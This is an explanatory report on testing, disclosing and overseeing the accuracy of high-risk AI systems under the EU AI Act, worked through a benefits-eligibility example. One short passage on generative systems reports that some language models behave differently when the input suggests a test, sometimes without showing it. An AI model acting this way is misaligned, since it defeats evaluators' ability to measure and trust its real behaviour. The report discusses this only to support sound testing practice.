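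When ineligible applications are rare, a random sample consists mostly of eligible ones. The provider can review far fewer files by collecting the two kinds separately. It still needs 139 ineligible applications to measure recall, and it needs 457 eligible ones to confirm a false-alarm rate of 5% to within 2 points. The total is 596 files instead of 6,950. Testing five groups requires 2,980.

Because precision depends on the mix of cases, the provider has to convert the 84% it would measure on these 596 files to the office's real rate of 2%:

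precision = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

This result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Precision is 38% if the true rate is 3%, but only 21% if it is 7%. With 1,825 eligible files, the margin on the false-alarm rate shrinks to 1 percentage point, and the range for precision narrows to between 23% and 31%. This still requires only 1,964 files in total.

A more serious problem arises when the ineligible applications in the test are all files that caseworkers have already rejected. These are the easiest to collect, but they leave out the ineligible applications that caseworkers miss. Suppose caseworkers catch 160 of every 200 ineligible applications, and the system finds 95% of those but only 70% of the 40 that caseworkers miss. Its recall would be 95% in a test on rejected files, but its true recall is (152 + 28) / 200 = 90%.

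To avoid this, reviewers have to look for ineligible applications among the ones that the office accepted. This is slow, because if they re-examined 1,000 of the 9,330 applications that the system doesn't flag, they would expect to find only two of its 20 misses. They can do better by checking many applications that scored just below the cut-off and few that scored far below it, then weighting each one by the number of applications it stands for.

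### Are the stated probabilities right?

A system is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that answers given an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. To test this, the provider groups the test cases by their stated probability and compares that probability with how often the outcome occurred in each group. If the system gives 500 applications a 10% chance of being ineligible, about 50 of them should be. Chance would move that 10% share by less than 3 percentage points either way, so if only 25 applications (5%) are ineligible, the system is overstating the risk.

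Such an error leads to bad decisions even when the office has chosen its cut-off carefully. With the 9.1% cut-off that suits a ten-to-one weighting, the office would open these 500 files. It should leave them closed, because the real chance of 5% is below the cut-off.

AESIA says little about calibration beyond noting that an uncalibrated model's stated certainty can be unreliable, and it doesn't explain how to check. In its false-complaint example, the developers choose the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen false complaint scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. It is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guesswork. This metric can't reveal poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

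The same metric does not account for how rare false complaints are. For the benefits system, it would normally be at least 0.92, which looks excellent even though 73% of the system's flags are wrong. In an annex, AESIA recommends a precision-recall curve for unbalanced data, and its developers add the full table of hits, misses and false alarms to their documentation.

In AESIA's other example, a system that ranks employees for promotion, the developers train several models and use their agreement as a measure of confidence. This technique is common, but models that learned from the same biased promotion records may well agree on the same wrong answer. The developers would still have to check how often the models are right when they agree.

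### Errors in the answer key

Every calculation so far assumes that the ground truth, the set of answers the provider scores the system against, is correct. AESIA gives no advice on what to do when it isn't. In its example, the complaints reach the developers already classified as true or false. If the people who classified them were too quick to disbelieve certain complainants, a system that copied their prejudice would be scored as perfectly accurate.

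Even a few random labeling errors can distort an accuracy figure when the cases of interest are rare. Suppose reviewers correctly label all 200 ineligible applications but mislabel 1% of the 9,800 eligible ones. The answer key then lists 298 applications as ineligible, and a perfect system, which flags only the real 200, gets a measured recall of 67%. A larger test would not help, because the share of wrong labels would stay the same.

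The usual remedy is to have two people label each case independently and a third settle their disagreements. The rate of agreement is also worth reporting, since it gives a rough idea of how far to trust the key. Rechecking only the cases where the system and the key disagree takes less work, but it favours the system. It can turn an apparent mistake into a correct answer, but it misses cases where the system and the key give the same wrong answer.

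Statistical models can also help find bad questions. The method in Keller and colleagues' report estimates how difficult each question was for the 22 language models, and NIST suggests using these estimates to identify questions that may be faulty. If strong language models keep failing a question that experts consider easy, the answer key may be wrong.

### Systems that write text

Suppose the software company adds a feature that drafts letters explaining the office's decisions. There are many acceptable ways to write such a letter, so the company can't check each draft against a single correct answer.

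AESIA's advice is weakest here. The metrics it lists for language systems include BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. A letter that omitted "not" from "you are not entitled to this benefit" would still score high, because it would share nearly all its wording with the correct letter. AESIA also lists perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, and the developers in the false-complaint example adopt it as an extra measure of accuracy. Low perplexity shows that the model handles the language well, but not that it can tell a false complaint from a true one. AESIA suggests baselines such as BERT and GPT-3, which were already several years old when it revised the guide.

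The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more useful advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, so it doesn't cover how to build a new one, but a provider can use many of its methods.

The network builds on a draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers automated tests best suited to structured tasks with answers that a program can verify. They are less suited to subjective tasks and to tasks that involve a person, such as a caseworker who edits the letters. The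 American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes another NIST draft, from August, which sets out a four-stage method for tests that an organisation designs for itself and also covers ordinary statistical models.

### Rubrics and graders

The provider first needs a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for each score, which it should write with experts in the task. For a refusal letter, the criteria might be that it gives the real reason for the decision, states the correct appeal deadline and contains no invented facts. A letter with the wrong deadline should probably fail however well it reads, because an applicant who relies on it could lose the right to appeal. Judging letters against separate criteria also lets developers see what to fix.

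Experienced caseworkers could grade the letters, but they are slow and expensive, so many developers have another language model apply the rubric. The network accepts this if evaluators check the AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders or rubrics and measuring how often they agree.

AI graders still make sizeable errors. RAND, a US research institute, compared AI grading of open-ended answers with expert judgements and found normalised mean absolute errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. Its best single-rubric grader matched, and sometimes outperformed, the non-experts in a small preliminary pilot, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Over hundreds of letters, these errors may partly cancel out if the grader is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. They won't if it is always too lenient, and the provider could not then use its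 scores alone to confirm a pass rate to within 5 points.

A provider can use expert grades to correct the results of an AI grader that is too lenient. Suppose experts and the AI grader both mark the same 200 letters. The AI grader passes 184 (92%) and the experts pass 170 (85%), so the AI grader's pass rate is 7 points too high. If it then passes 92% of another 2,000 letters, the provider should subtract 7 points and report about 85%. The network recommends a more general version of this method, *prediction-powered inference*.

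The correction removes the bias, but the 2,000 letters add little precision. The 200 expert grades alone would give a margin of error of 4.9 points. If the AI grader and the experts disagree on 18 of the 200 letters, adding the 2,000 AI grades reduces the margin only to about 4.2 points. The gain would be much larger if the AI grader rarely disagreed with the experts.

### Tuning and unseen data

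Developers can overfit a generative system without retraining it, for example by rewriting its prompt (the instructions they give the model) until the test letters look good. The network says one of the most common and consequential mistakes is tuning a system on the same data used for its final test. It recommends using a handful of cases for early experiments, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

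Those shares are only a rule of thumb, and the number of cases in the final test matters more. To confirm a pass rate of 85% to within 5 points, the provider needs 196 cases in that test. With the network's shares, it would need to collect about 650 to 980 cases in total.

It is also harder to be sure that a language model hasn't seen the test data. The software company probably didn't train the underlying model and may not know which texts it learned from. A published set of model letters could easily be among them. The network advises keeping test questions or answers private, and switching off internet access during the test unless the task needs it, so the model can't look up the answers. In August 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It covers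 image analysis for now, so it won't help a provider of benefits software.

Some models also behave differently when the input suggests a test. The network asks evaluators to report any sign of this, but warns that a model may detect a test without its output showing this. Realistic case files reduce the problem somewhat because they contain fewer clues.

### Repeated runs

A language model can produce a good letter on one attempt and a bad one on the next, even from the same file. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero doesn't fully prevent this, because the output can still change depending on how the company running the model groups requests together. The network therefore recommends running each test case several times.

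How the provider combines the runs can change the result substantially. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of writing an acceptable letter on each attempt, independently of the others. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one acceptable letter is 99%, and the chance that all three are acceptable is 51%. An office that generates one draft per applicant should expect 80% of its drafts to be acceptable. The 99% figure applies only if the office generates three drafts per applicant and someone reads them and always picks an acceptable one when there is one.

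Running the same cases repeatedly also can't replace testing a wide range of cases. With 200 cases and a pass rate of 85%, the margin of error is about 5 points. If every case has the same 85% chance of passing on each attempt, generating five letters per case reduces the margin to about 2 points. But if the system always fails on the same 15% of cases, perhaps those involving a foreign pension, the extra letters don't reduce the margin at all.

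Real tasks fall somewhere between these extremes. In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their success varied more from question to question. On questions about logical validity, it was the other way round. An evaluator with money for more testing should add new questions to the table set, but could learn more about the logic set by running the same questions again.

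### When the underlying model changes

The letter-writing feature can change without the software company changing its own code. The supplier of the underlying model may replace it with a new version or alter how it runs, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such changes are hard to detect from overall scores. It advises evaluators to record the model version, supplier, settings and exact version of the test code, and to keep the full inputs and outputs.

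With those records, the provider can rerun the same cases after each known change and compare the results. A small sample can reveal a large drop in quality but not a modest one. With 200 letters before the change and 200 after, a fall in the pass rate from 85% to 80% could easily be due to chance, unless the provider compared the letters case by case.

The AI grader may change too. If a supplier update makes it stricter, the pass rate will fall even though the letters are as good as before. The provider can check for this before each retest by having the grader re-mark the 200 letters that experts have already marked.

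## What must providers disclose about accuracy?

Under the AI Act, three groups can get different parts of what a provider learns from testing about when its system goes wrong. Deployers receive the instructions for use, authorities can request the technical documentation, and a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for an explanation. The table lists the accuracy items in each, based on the European Commission's text of Article 13, Annex IV and Article 86.

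| Item | Instructions for use | Technical documentation | Explanation to the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy and its metrics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy for specific groups | "When appropriate" | Yes | No |
| What can make accuracy worse | Yes | Yes, as limits on performance | No |
| Why the metrics suit the system | No | Yes | No |
| Test procedures and signed reports | No | Yes | No |
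| Facts about the test data | "When appropriate" | Yes | No |
| Planned changes to performance | Yes | Yes, in detail | No |
| Plan for evaluating performance after sale | No | Yes | No |
| The system's role in the decision | No | No | Yes |

The row on groups matters most to a benefits office. If the system is far more likely to wrongly flag applicants who use an interpreter, as in the earlier example, the provider must report this in the technical documentation but could leave it out of the instructions. Leaving it out seems hard to justify, and it would be sensible for an office to require group figures in its contract.

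The provider must prepare the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. It must also keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 11*, small firms and small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown the small-firm category) can use a simplified version. These duties don't give the deployer a right to read the documentation, except for the instructions for use, which are part of it.

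AESIA (2025), in its guide to technical documentation, adds that the signed and dated test reports should state the results and the versions of the data and the system. The documentation should also give the minimum acceptable value of each accuracy metric. For the people overseeing the system, AESIA recommends a description of typical failures and their causes, a confidence interval, and sample cases that the system tends to get right or wrong. The sample cases may well be the most useful to a caseworker, who can compare them with the case she is reviewing.

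The affected person learns much less. The explanation under Article 86 has to cover only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused applicant could learn that the system flagged her application and that a caseworker then found undeclared income, but Article 86 gives her no right to learn that 73% of the system's flags are wrong.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), published on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Disclosing the error rate would help them, because an applicant who knows that most flags are wrong has good reason to ask what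 else the caseworker checked. The office could include the figure in its notice to applicants at almost no cost.

### Two accuracy statements for the same system

Suppose the software company in the benefits example is writing the accuracy paragraph of its instructions. It could write this:

> We tested the system on thousands of real applications. It is 94.9% accurate.

Both sentences are true. A statement that the office could check would be longer:

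> Version 3.2 flags applications for a caseworker to check, but does not decide who is eligible. We tested it on 10,000 applications, drawn at random from those that three benefits offices received over six months. We used none of them to develop the system. Two caseworkers judged each application independently, and a third settled disagreements. The system flagged 180 of the 200 ineligible applications, a recall of 90%, give or take 4 points. It also flagged 490 of the 9,800 eligible applications, so about 27% of its flags were right, give or take 3 points. In the test, 2% of applications were ineligible. If 1% of yours are, about 15% of flags should be right, and if 4% are, about 43%. The system wrongly flagged 25% of eligible applicants who used an interpreter, and under 3% of the others. It found 17 of the 20 ineligible applications in the interpreter group, but 20 is too few for a reliable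 recall figure. It wrongly flagged 12% of eligible applicants who sent scanned handwritten forms. If 2% of your applications are ineligible, the system should flag 600 to 740 per 10,000. We would like to hear from you if a month falls outside this range, or if fewer than 22% of flags turn out to be right.

The short statement leaves out what the system does, so a manager could take it to mean that the system decides eligibility correctly 19 times out of 20. The first line of the longer statement prevents this misreading. The office can also use the version number to check whether the figures still apply after an update.

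"Thousands of real applications" could include some that the company used for training, or half of them could have been ineligible. The description of the test lets the office compare the test cases with its own. For instance, an office with many seasonal workers could ask whether any of the three test offices had them too.

The office can calculate any metric it likes, including the 94.9% accuracy, from the counts of right and wrong flags. It can't work out the counts from the 94.9% alone, because a system that missed 180 of the 200 ineligible applications and wrongly flagged 330 eligible ones would also make 510 mistakes and have the same accuracy.

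The line on other shares of ineligible applications is included because precision depends on that share. Its figures hold only if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same from office to office, which the provider should check if it can. The office can use the lines on interpreters and handwritten forms to see which files need extra care, perhaps giving them to caseworkers who speak the applicant's language.

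The office can compare the last line with its own monthly figures. Chance alone would push the number of flags outside the range in fewer than one month in a hundred. A number outside it could mean the system has a fault or the share of ineligible applications has changed. In either case, the office should stop relying on the declared 27%. The office can't check the declared recall this way, because its caseworkers don't normally look for ineligible applications among the files the system doesn't flag.

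### Model cards

The longer statement resembles part of a *model card*, a short document that describes a model in a standard order. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2019. A card covers the model's intended uses, the groups and conditions that could affect its performance, the metrics, the test and training data, the results for each group, and any warnings. Many AI developers now publish one with each model.

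Schnurr's 2025 paper on accuracy and transparency suggests that instructions for use could build on model cards by adding the system's risks and an account of how the model fits into the wider system. A deployer buys the whole system, and parts other than the model can change the results. If the benefits system also contains a simple rule that flags every application with a missing document, caseworkers would see the rule's flags mixed with the model's. The model card would give the precision of the model's flags alone, which could be quite different from the precision of the mixture.

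A standard format also doesn't guarantee informative contents. A provider can enter raw accuracy under "metrics", give little detail in the group results and still have a card that looks complete.

The United States has tried making such a disclosure compulsory in health care. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. The list has separate entries for performance on data from the same source as the training data and performance on outside data. This helps hospitals because their patients' data usually comes from outside the training source. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping the requirement as part of wider deregulation, so buyers should check the current rule before relying on this information.

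### Spanish guidance and the European draft standard

AESIA's (2025) transparency guide sets out twelve measures for meeting Article 13. One is to describe the system's behaviour overall, for groups of similar cases, and for a single case. Another is to adapt the language to each reader. In AESIA's example of a system that grants financial aid to families, managers get accuracy figures in plain language, technicians get the same information in technical terms, and families get the reasons for their own result. AESIA also recommends a web page or wiki covering the system's performance, its potential biases and a log of changes.

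The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that could show compliance. For accuracy, the most useful is probably the one in which the provider sets a minimum value for each metric, below which the system must be retrained or switched off. But AESIA assigns 13 of the 32 documents to the deployer alone, including an analysis of whether the system is too complex to be transparent. This fits badly with AESIA's documentation guide, which, like the Act, makes the provider solely responsible for preparing technical documentation. Few benefits offices could produce 13 documents for each system they buy, so an office could reasonably treat most of the list as questions to ask the provider.

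A European standard on transparency may settle some of this. CEN/CENELEC are drafting it as prEN 18229-2, part 2 of their *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to its public summary, the standard will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The summary doesn't list what providers will have to disclose. Like the planned accuracy standard, this one covers all sectors, so it might prescribe a format for reporting metrics, but it probably won't specify which groups a provider of benefits software should report on.

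### Is an accuracy figure enough to interpret an output?

Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This could mean knowing how far to trust the system's flags in general, or why it flagged a particular application. The interpretation chosen affects which kinds of model a provider can use.

Schnurr favours the first reading. In his view, information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the requirement. He would require more only where analysis of a particular field, such as credit or hiring, showed it was necessary. His main concern is the loss of accuracy. Complex models are often more accurate because they capture complicated patterns, some of which a model simple enough for people to follow usually has to leave out. Article 13 gives him some support, since its items on explaining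 and interpreting outputs apply only "where applicable".

Others expect more. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explanation techniques to four points in Article 13. AESIA wants providers to choose the simplest model that meets the business need. It also wants systems to give *counterfactual* explanations, which tell a person what would have changed the result. For example, a family refused aid might learn that it would have qualified if its application had included a dependent relative.

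The best argument for explaining individual outputs is that a caseworker can't tell from an error rate which outputs are wrong. She knows that about 490 of the month's 670 flags are mistaken, but not whether the one in front of her is. If the system reports that it flagged the file because the declared income is €400 below the tax record, she knows where to look. If the tax record includes a job that the applicant has since left, she can dismiss the flag in minutes. This argument is strong for files full of facts that a person can check, but weaker for a photograph of a mole, which a doctor can examine directly.

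Article 86 also adds some pressure, though less than it might seem, because a caseworker who has examined the file properly can explain the decision from her own findings, even if the system gave no reasons. But if caseworkers only follow the system's flags, their office would have very little to tell an applicant.

However, explanations have serious limits. One technique builds a simple model that imitates a complex one, using the complex model's outputs for many inputs. AESIA recommends this for "black box" systems but admits that it doesn't make them fully transparent. A provider may report how often the two models agree, but that figure can mislead in the same way as raw accuracy. The benefits system leaves 9,330 of 10,000 applications unflagged, so a simple model that never flagged anyone would agree with it 93.3% of the time without explaining any of its flags.

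Other techniques rank the inputs by how much they contributed to an output. When two inputs carry much the same information, such as rent and postcode, either one may be ranked higher, and two techniques can produce different rankings for the same output. Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem because each output usually has several, and somebody has to choose which to show. For example, an application might not have been flagged if the declared income had been slightly higher, or if the household had been smaller. Publishing every explanation could help dishonest applicants avoid a flag, and AESIA advises withholding information that outsiders could exploit.

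An explanation describes how the system reached its output, but it doesn't establish that the output is correct. The reason for a wrong flag can sound as sensible as the reason for a right one, so a caseworker needs the error rate as well as the explanation.

Both sides make assumptions about how much accuracy a simpler model would lose. In its aid example, AESIA rules out neural networks because the gain in accuracy "might not be relevant", but it doesn't measure that gain. Schnurr expects a loss in most cases, but its size varies a lot from task to task. A provider can measure the loss by building both kinds of model. If a readable decision tree found 178 of the 200 ineligible applications, with no more false alarms, there would be little reason to prefer a black box that found 180. If the tree found only 140, the office would have to choose between a readable model and one that found 40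 more ineligible applications.

### Building on another company's model

Many providers now build their systems on another company's general-purpose model. They must declare the accuracy of the whole system, even though they may know little about how that company trained and tested the model.

This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a provider can in principle test the finished system on its own (Schnurr, 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*). The software company doesn't need the model maker's test data to count how many ineligible applications its product finds. It would have to run that test anyway, because a good score on general questions is a poor predictor of performance on benefit applications.

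The provider lacks information about what causes the errors. Suppose the benefits system uses a general-purpose model to read five figures from each applicant's payslips, and the supplier reports that the model reads 98% of figures correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance of reading all five correctly is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Nearly one application in ten would then contain a wrong figure, which could produce many of the false alarms. If the 98% is an average of 99% on printed payslips and 85% on photographed ones, the company could reduce the problem by asking for better images. This is much harder to discover from the finished system's error rate alone.

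Schnurr lists what suppliers could share with providers: average performance; how performance varies across inputs, settings and time; what can make it worse; how they measured it; and any updates. Suppliers may resist because performance data can be commercially sensitive. He suggests that they publish general information and share sensitive results privately, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. He also wants suppliers to announce relevant changes without being asked, since providers may not know about them.

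The Act gives providers some leverage over their suppliers. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* requires a provider and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text explicitly names suppliers of an "AI model". Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Before the amendment passed, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes*, from the news service MLex, reported a provisional deal to extend the duty to makers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable.

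Article 25 also covers deployers that become providers, as the benefits office would if it used a general-purpose chatbot to screen applications. The chatbot's original provider would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, where these are relevant. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An office that ignored such a statement would take on a provider's duties without a right to the original provider's help.

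The written agreement is harder to arrange when the provider has no direct contact with the model's maker. The software company might rent the model through a cloud service, or buy a finished assistant from a firm that itself rents the model. Schnurr proposes passing information along the existing chain of contracts, with each supplier getting what it needs from the one before. This is practical, but he acknowledges that Article 25 largely does not cover what suppliers further up the chain owe each other. A cloud service may therefore never receive the test results it would need to pass on.

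Schnurr would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about and had accepted such a use. This would protect small toolmakers from duties they never expected, but it would also give large model makers an easy way to avoid sharing their results. As with his 2025 paper, companies supported or contributed to the project, and the same disclaimer applies. This time they included Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and a narrow duty would suit any company that sells access to models.

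The provider has to document its own choices, whatever the supplier shares. AESIA wants the technical documentation to identify the version of the third-party model, refer to the supplier's documentation, and explain why the provider chose the model and how it dealt with the drawbacks. It should also record whether the supplier developed the model with high-risk uses in mind. Many general-purpose models will not have been developed that way, so their providers will have to rely mostly on their own tests.

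## What must human overseers be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act lists five abilities that a system's design must give its overseers. Most of them are hard to check as worded, because nobody can see whether a caseworker "understands" a system or "remains aware" of a tendency. An office that wants evidence has to find tasks that a person with the ability can do and a person without it can't. For the benefits office, the evidence might look like this:

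| Ability | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Know the limits | She attended a course | She can pick out the files on which the system does badly |
| Resist automation bias | She signed a notice about it | She clears eligible applicants whom the system wrongly flagged |
| Interpret the output | The screen shows an explanation | She knows that about 27 in 100 flags are right |
| Overrule the system | The screen has an override button | She dismisses wrong flags and upholds right ones |
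| Stop the system | The screen has a stop button | In a drill, staff halt the system quickly and carry on by hand |

The office also needs the weak evidence, because caseworkers can't override the system if it has no override button. But the office could collect all of that evidence even if its caseworkers refuse everyone the system flags.

A caseworker may fail one of the tasks because the provider designed a confusing screen or because the office gave her only four minutes per file. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, recommends looking for causes like these before blaming the operator. Providers have a reason to run such tests themselves, because their technical documentation must assess the oversight measures, as the German engineering association VDE notes in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026).

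### Knowing the limits and reading the output

The EDPS wants training to include cases the system got wrong, since research has found that seeing failures can reduce automation bias. The office can test caseworkers afterwards by giving each one 20 flagged files and asking which flags are most likely to be wrong. Caseworkers should pick the files of applicants who used an interpreter or sent scanned handwritten forms, because the provider's longer accuracy statement gives higher false-alarm rates for both groups.

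Overseers must also be able to notice unexpected performance, which they cannot detect from any single file. The office could test this by showing a supervisor a mock monthly report with 820 flags, when the provider's stated range is 600 to 740, and seeing whether she asks about it.

Caseworkers also need to know the job itself. In its consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (AP) suggests asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends testing this periodically. AP accepts that in fields such as medicine, one person can't always master both the subject and the algorithm, and suggests using a team in such cases.

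A single question may be enough to test interpretation: "The system has flagged this applicant. Before you open the file, how likely is it that she is ineligible?" The correct answer is about 27%. A caseworker who says 95% has probably confused precision with raw accuracy and will read the file expecting to find something wrong.

The screen can encourage that mistake. AP warns that a red risk score can imply fraud where there is none, and that a score of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know what it is based on. The provider can measure the effect of the color by showing two groups of caseworkers the same files, with red labels for one group and neutral labels for the other. If the group shown red labels refuses more eligible applicants, the provider should change the label.

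### Overruling the system and stopping it

People who have an override button may not feel free to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. The AP gives the example of a manager who sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct it.

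The EDPS's 2026 checklist suggests tracking how often people override the system, but this figure is useful only alongside the system's error rate. An external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could be reasonable if the algorithm were right 95% of the time. But in the benefits office, caseworkers who upheld 95% of the flags would dismiss only about 34 of the 670, and so refuse at least 456 eligible people a month.

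Even when the override rate matches the error rate, caseworkers may be dismissing the wrong flags. If they dismissed 490 flags at random, they would let through about 132 of the 180 ineligible applications and refuse about 132 eligible people. To check, the office needs a second person to re-examine a sample of both dismissed and upheld flags.

Stopping the system takes a different kind of authority because it affects everybody's work. EDPS wants operators to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) asks for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it.

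The Act also requires the system to halt "in a safe state", and it isn't obvious what that means for benefits. Freezing every application could cause people to miss their rent, while approving them all would mean paying ineligible applicants. The office might sensibly have caseworkers process applications by hand, starting with the urgent ones.

The office can rehearse this by telling a caseworker that the system has started flagging everybody with a foreign pension, then timing how long it takes to stop the flags. At about 34 flags per working day, the system would produce about 67 more during a two-day wait for a manager's approval.

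### What the draft European standard covers

CEN/CENELEC's planned standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*. The German standards body DIN published the English draft in August 2026. The standard appears as 18229-1 in older guidance, including AESIA's, because logging, transparency and oversight were originally covered in one part.

The public contents list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If these terms have their ordinary meanings, the benefits office could use all three. It could recheck a sample of last month's decisions, set an alert for when monthly flags pass 740, and have someone watch the queue during the day.

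The choice among them depends partly on how quickly harm follows an error. The draft has an entry on the "reaction timeframe" and another on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A caseworker can take a day to review a flag if the applicant loses nothing in the meantime, but someone supervising a self-driving car may have only a second or two. EDPS suggests measuring operators' average reaction time. If harm happens faster than that, the provider needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on a person.

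Retrospective review protects individuals least of the three. EDPS notes that it finds errors only after decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never benefit. AESIA generally advises against relying on after-the-fact oversight for high-risk systems because the harm can be hard to reverse, and usually recommends *human-in-the-loop* oversight, where a person validates each action. Still, retrospective review can reveal patterns that a caseworker handling one file at a time would miss, such as a high error rate among applicants who use interpreters.

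The draft lists awareness of automation bias and testing for it as separate entries, so a warning in the training material may not be enough. The contents list doesn't specify a test method or a pass mark.

The draft also lists four functions for intervening: disregard, override, reverse and safe-state transition. In everyday language, a caseworker disregards a flag by deciding without it, overrides it by replacing it with her own finding, and reverses a decision by undoing it after it has taken effect. An office should check that its software can do all of these, because dismissing a flag does not restore a benefit that has already stopped.

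This standard, like the planned transparency standard, is mainly for providers, according to the public abstract from CEN/CENELEC. Its contents list includes conditions for leaving oversight measures to the deployer and an entry on the instructions for use, so the benefits office will probably encounter the standard mostly through the provider's instructions.

### Planting errors on purpose

AESIA recommends a *forced error mode* for testing automation bias. The provider builds a function that deliberately makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before launch and in training, then analyses how people respond. In one of AESIA's examples, the system proposes an amount of family aid that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range.

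AESIA doesn't specify how many errors to plant or what share people should catch. The benefits office could start with 50 past applications that two experienced caseworkers independently judged eligible, and have the system flag them all. These should resemble the system's real mistakes, because almost anybody can catch an absurd one. The office should mix in about 18 ineligible applications that the system flags correctly, to keep the share of correct flags near the usual 27%. Without them, a caseworker could get a perfect score by dismissing every flag. Caseworkers then judge all 68 files on their normal screen in their normal time.

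Suppose the caseworkers clear 40 of the 50 eligible applicants. Their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89% by Wilson's method. The office therefore can't be confident that they catch even 70% of such errors. To narrow the margin to about 5 percentage points either way, it would need about 246 planted errors.

The test reveals even less about individuals. If ten caseworkers each get five planted errors and one of them catches four, her interval runs from about 38% to 96%. The office should still look at the individual results, because eight people who catch everything and two who catch nothing also add up to 40 out of 50. (In that case the interval for the whole group would be too narrow, since it assumes that the mistakes are independent.)

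The ten failures may also be due to hard files rather than automation bias. To find out, the office can give the same 50 applications, without flags, to other caseworkers of similar experience. If they clear 47, the flags probably caused about seven of the ten mistakes. If they clear only 40, the office should spend its money on training in the eligibility rules. AP suggests a related check called *cognitive forcing*, in which reviewers make several decisions before seeing the algorithm's output, so that the office can compare their decisions with the output.

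### Can an office plant errors in live work?

AESIA allows the forced error mode only in test environments, because using it in real work could lead to a wrong decision. If a caseworker missed a planted flag on a genuine application, an eligible family could lose its benefit. The drawback is that people who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

Airport security software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends this idea as a way to keep overseers alert. The Dutch authority has also suggested "mystery shopping" with deliberately wrong data or outputs, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025).

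The benefits office could copy the airports by adding invented applicants to the live queue and removing them before any letter or payment goes out. This is much safer than changing the output on a real person's file, which the office shouldn't do. It also meets the condition in the EDPS checklist that planted anomalies must not affect individuals or make operators perform worse. Ten invented files a month would add about 1.5% to the caseworkers' workload, so real applicants would wait slightly longer.

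Planted errors can also change how much reviewers trust the system. The benefits caseworkers already see 490 wrong flags a month, so ten more would hardly affect their trust. But if a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the office plants 20 more errors among them, reviewers will see it fail about 2% of the time and may start overruling correct outputs. Telling reviewers immediately which errors were planted helps prevent this.

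The extra errors may also inflate the test results. EDPS notes that vigilance falls when failures are rare, so reviewers may catch a larger share in a month with 21 errors than in a month with one.

Staff who discover a secret test may resent it or concentrate on spotting the fake files. It seems best to tell them that tests happen but not when, and to use the results to improve training, screens and workloads. Disciplining caseworkers over the results would give them a reason to avoid risk, perhaps by passing every doubtful file to a manager.

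### Checklists or experiments?

A forced-error test is a small experiment, and many organisations will prefer a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two approaches in a short paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* It is an argument about how compliance testing could develop and contains no experiment.

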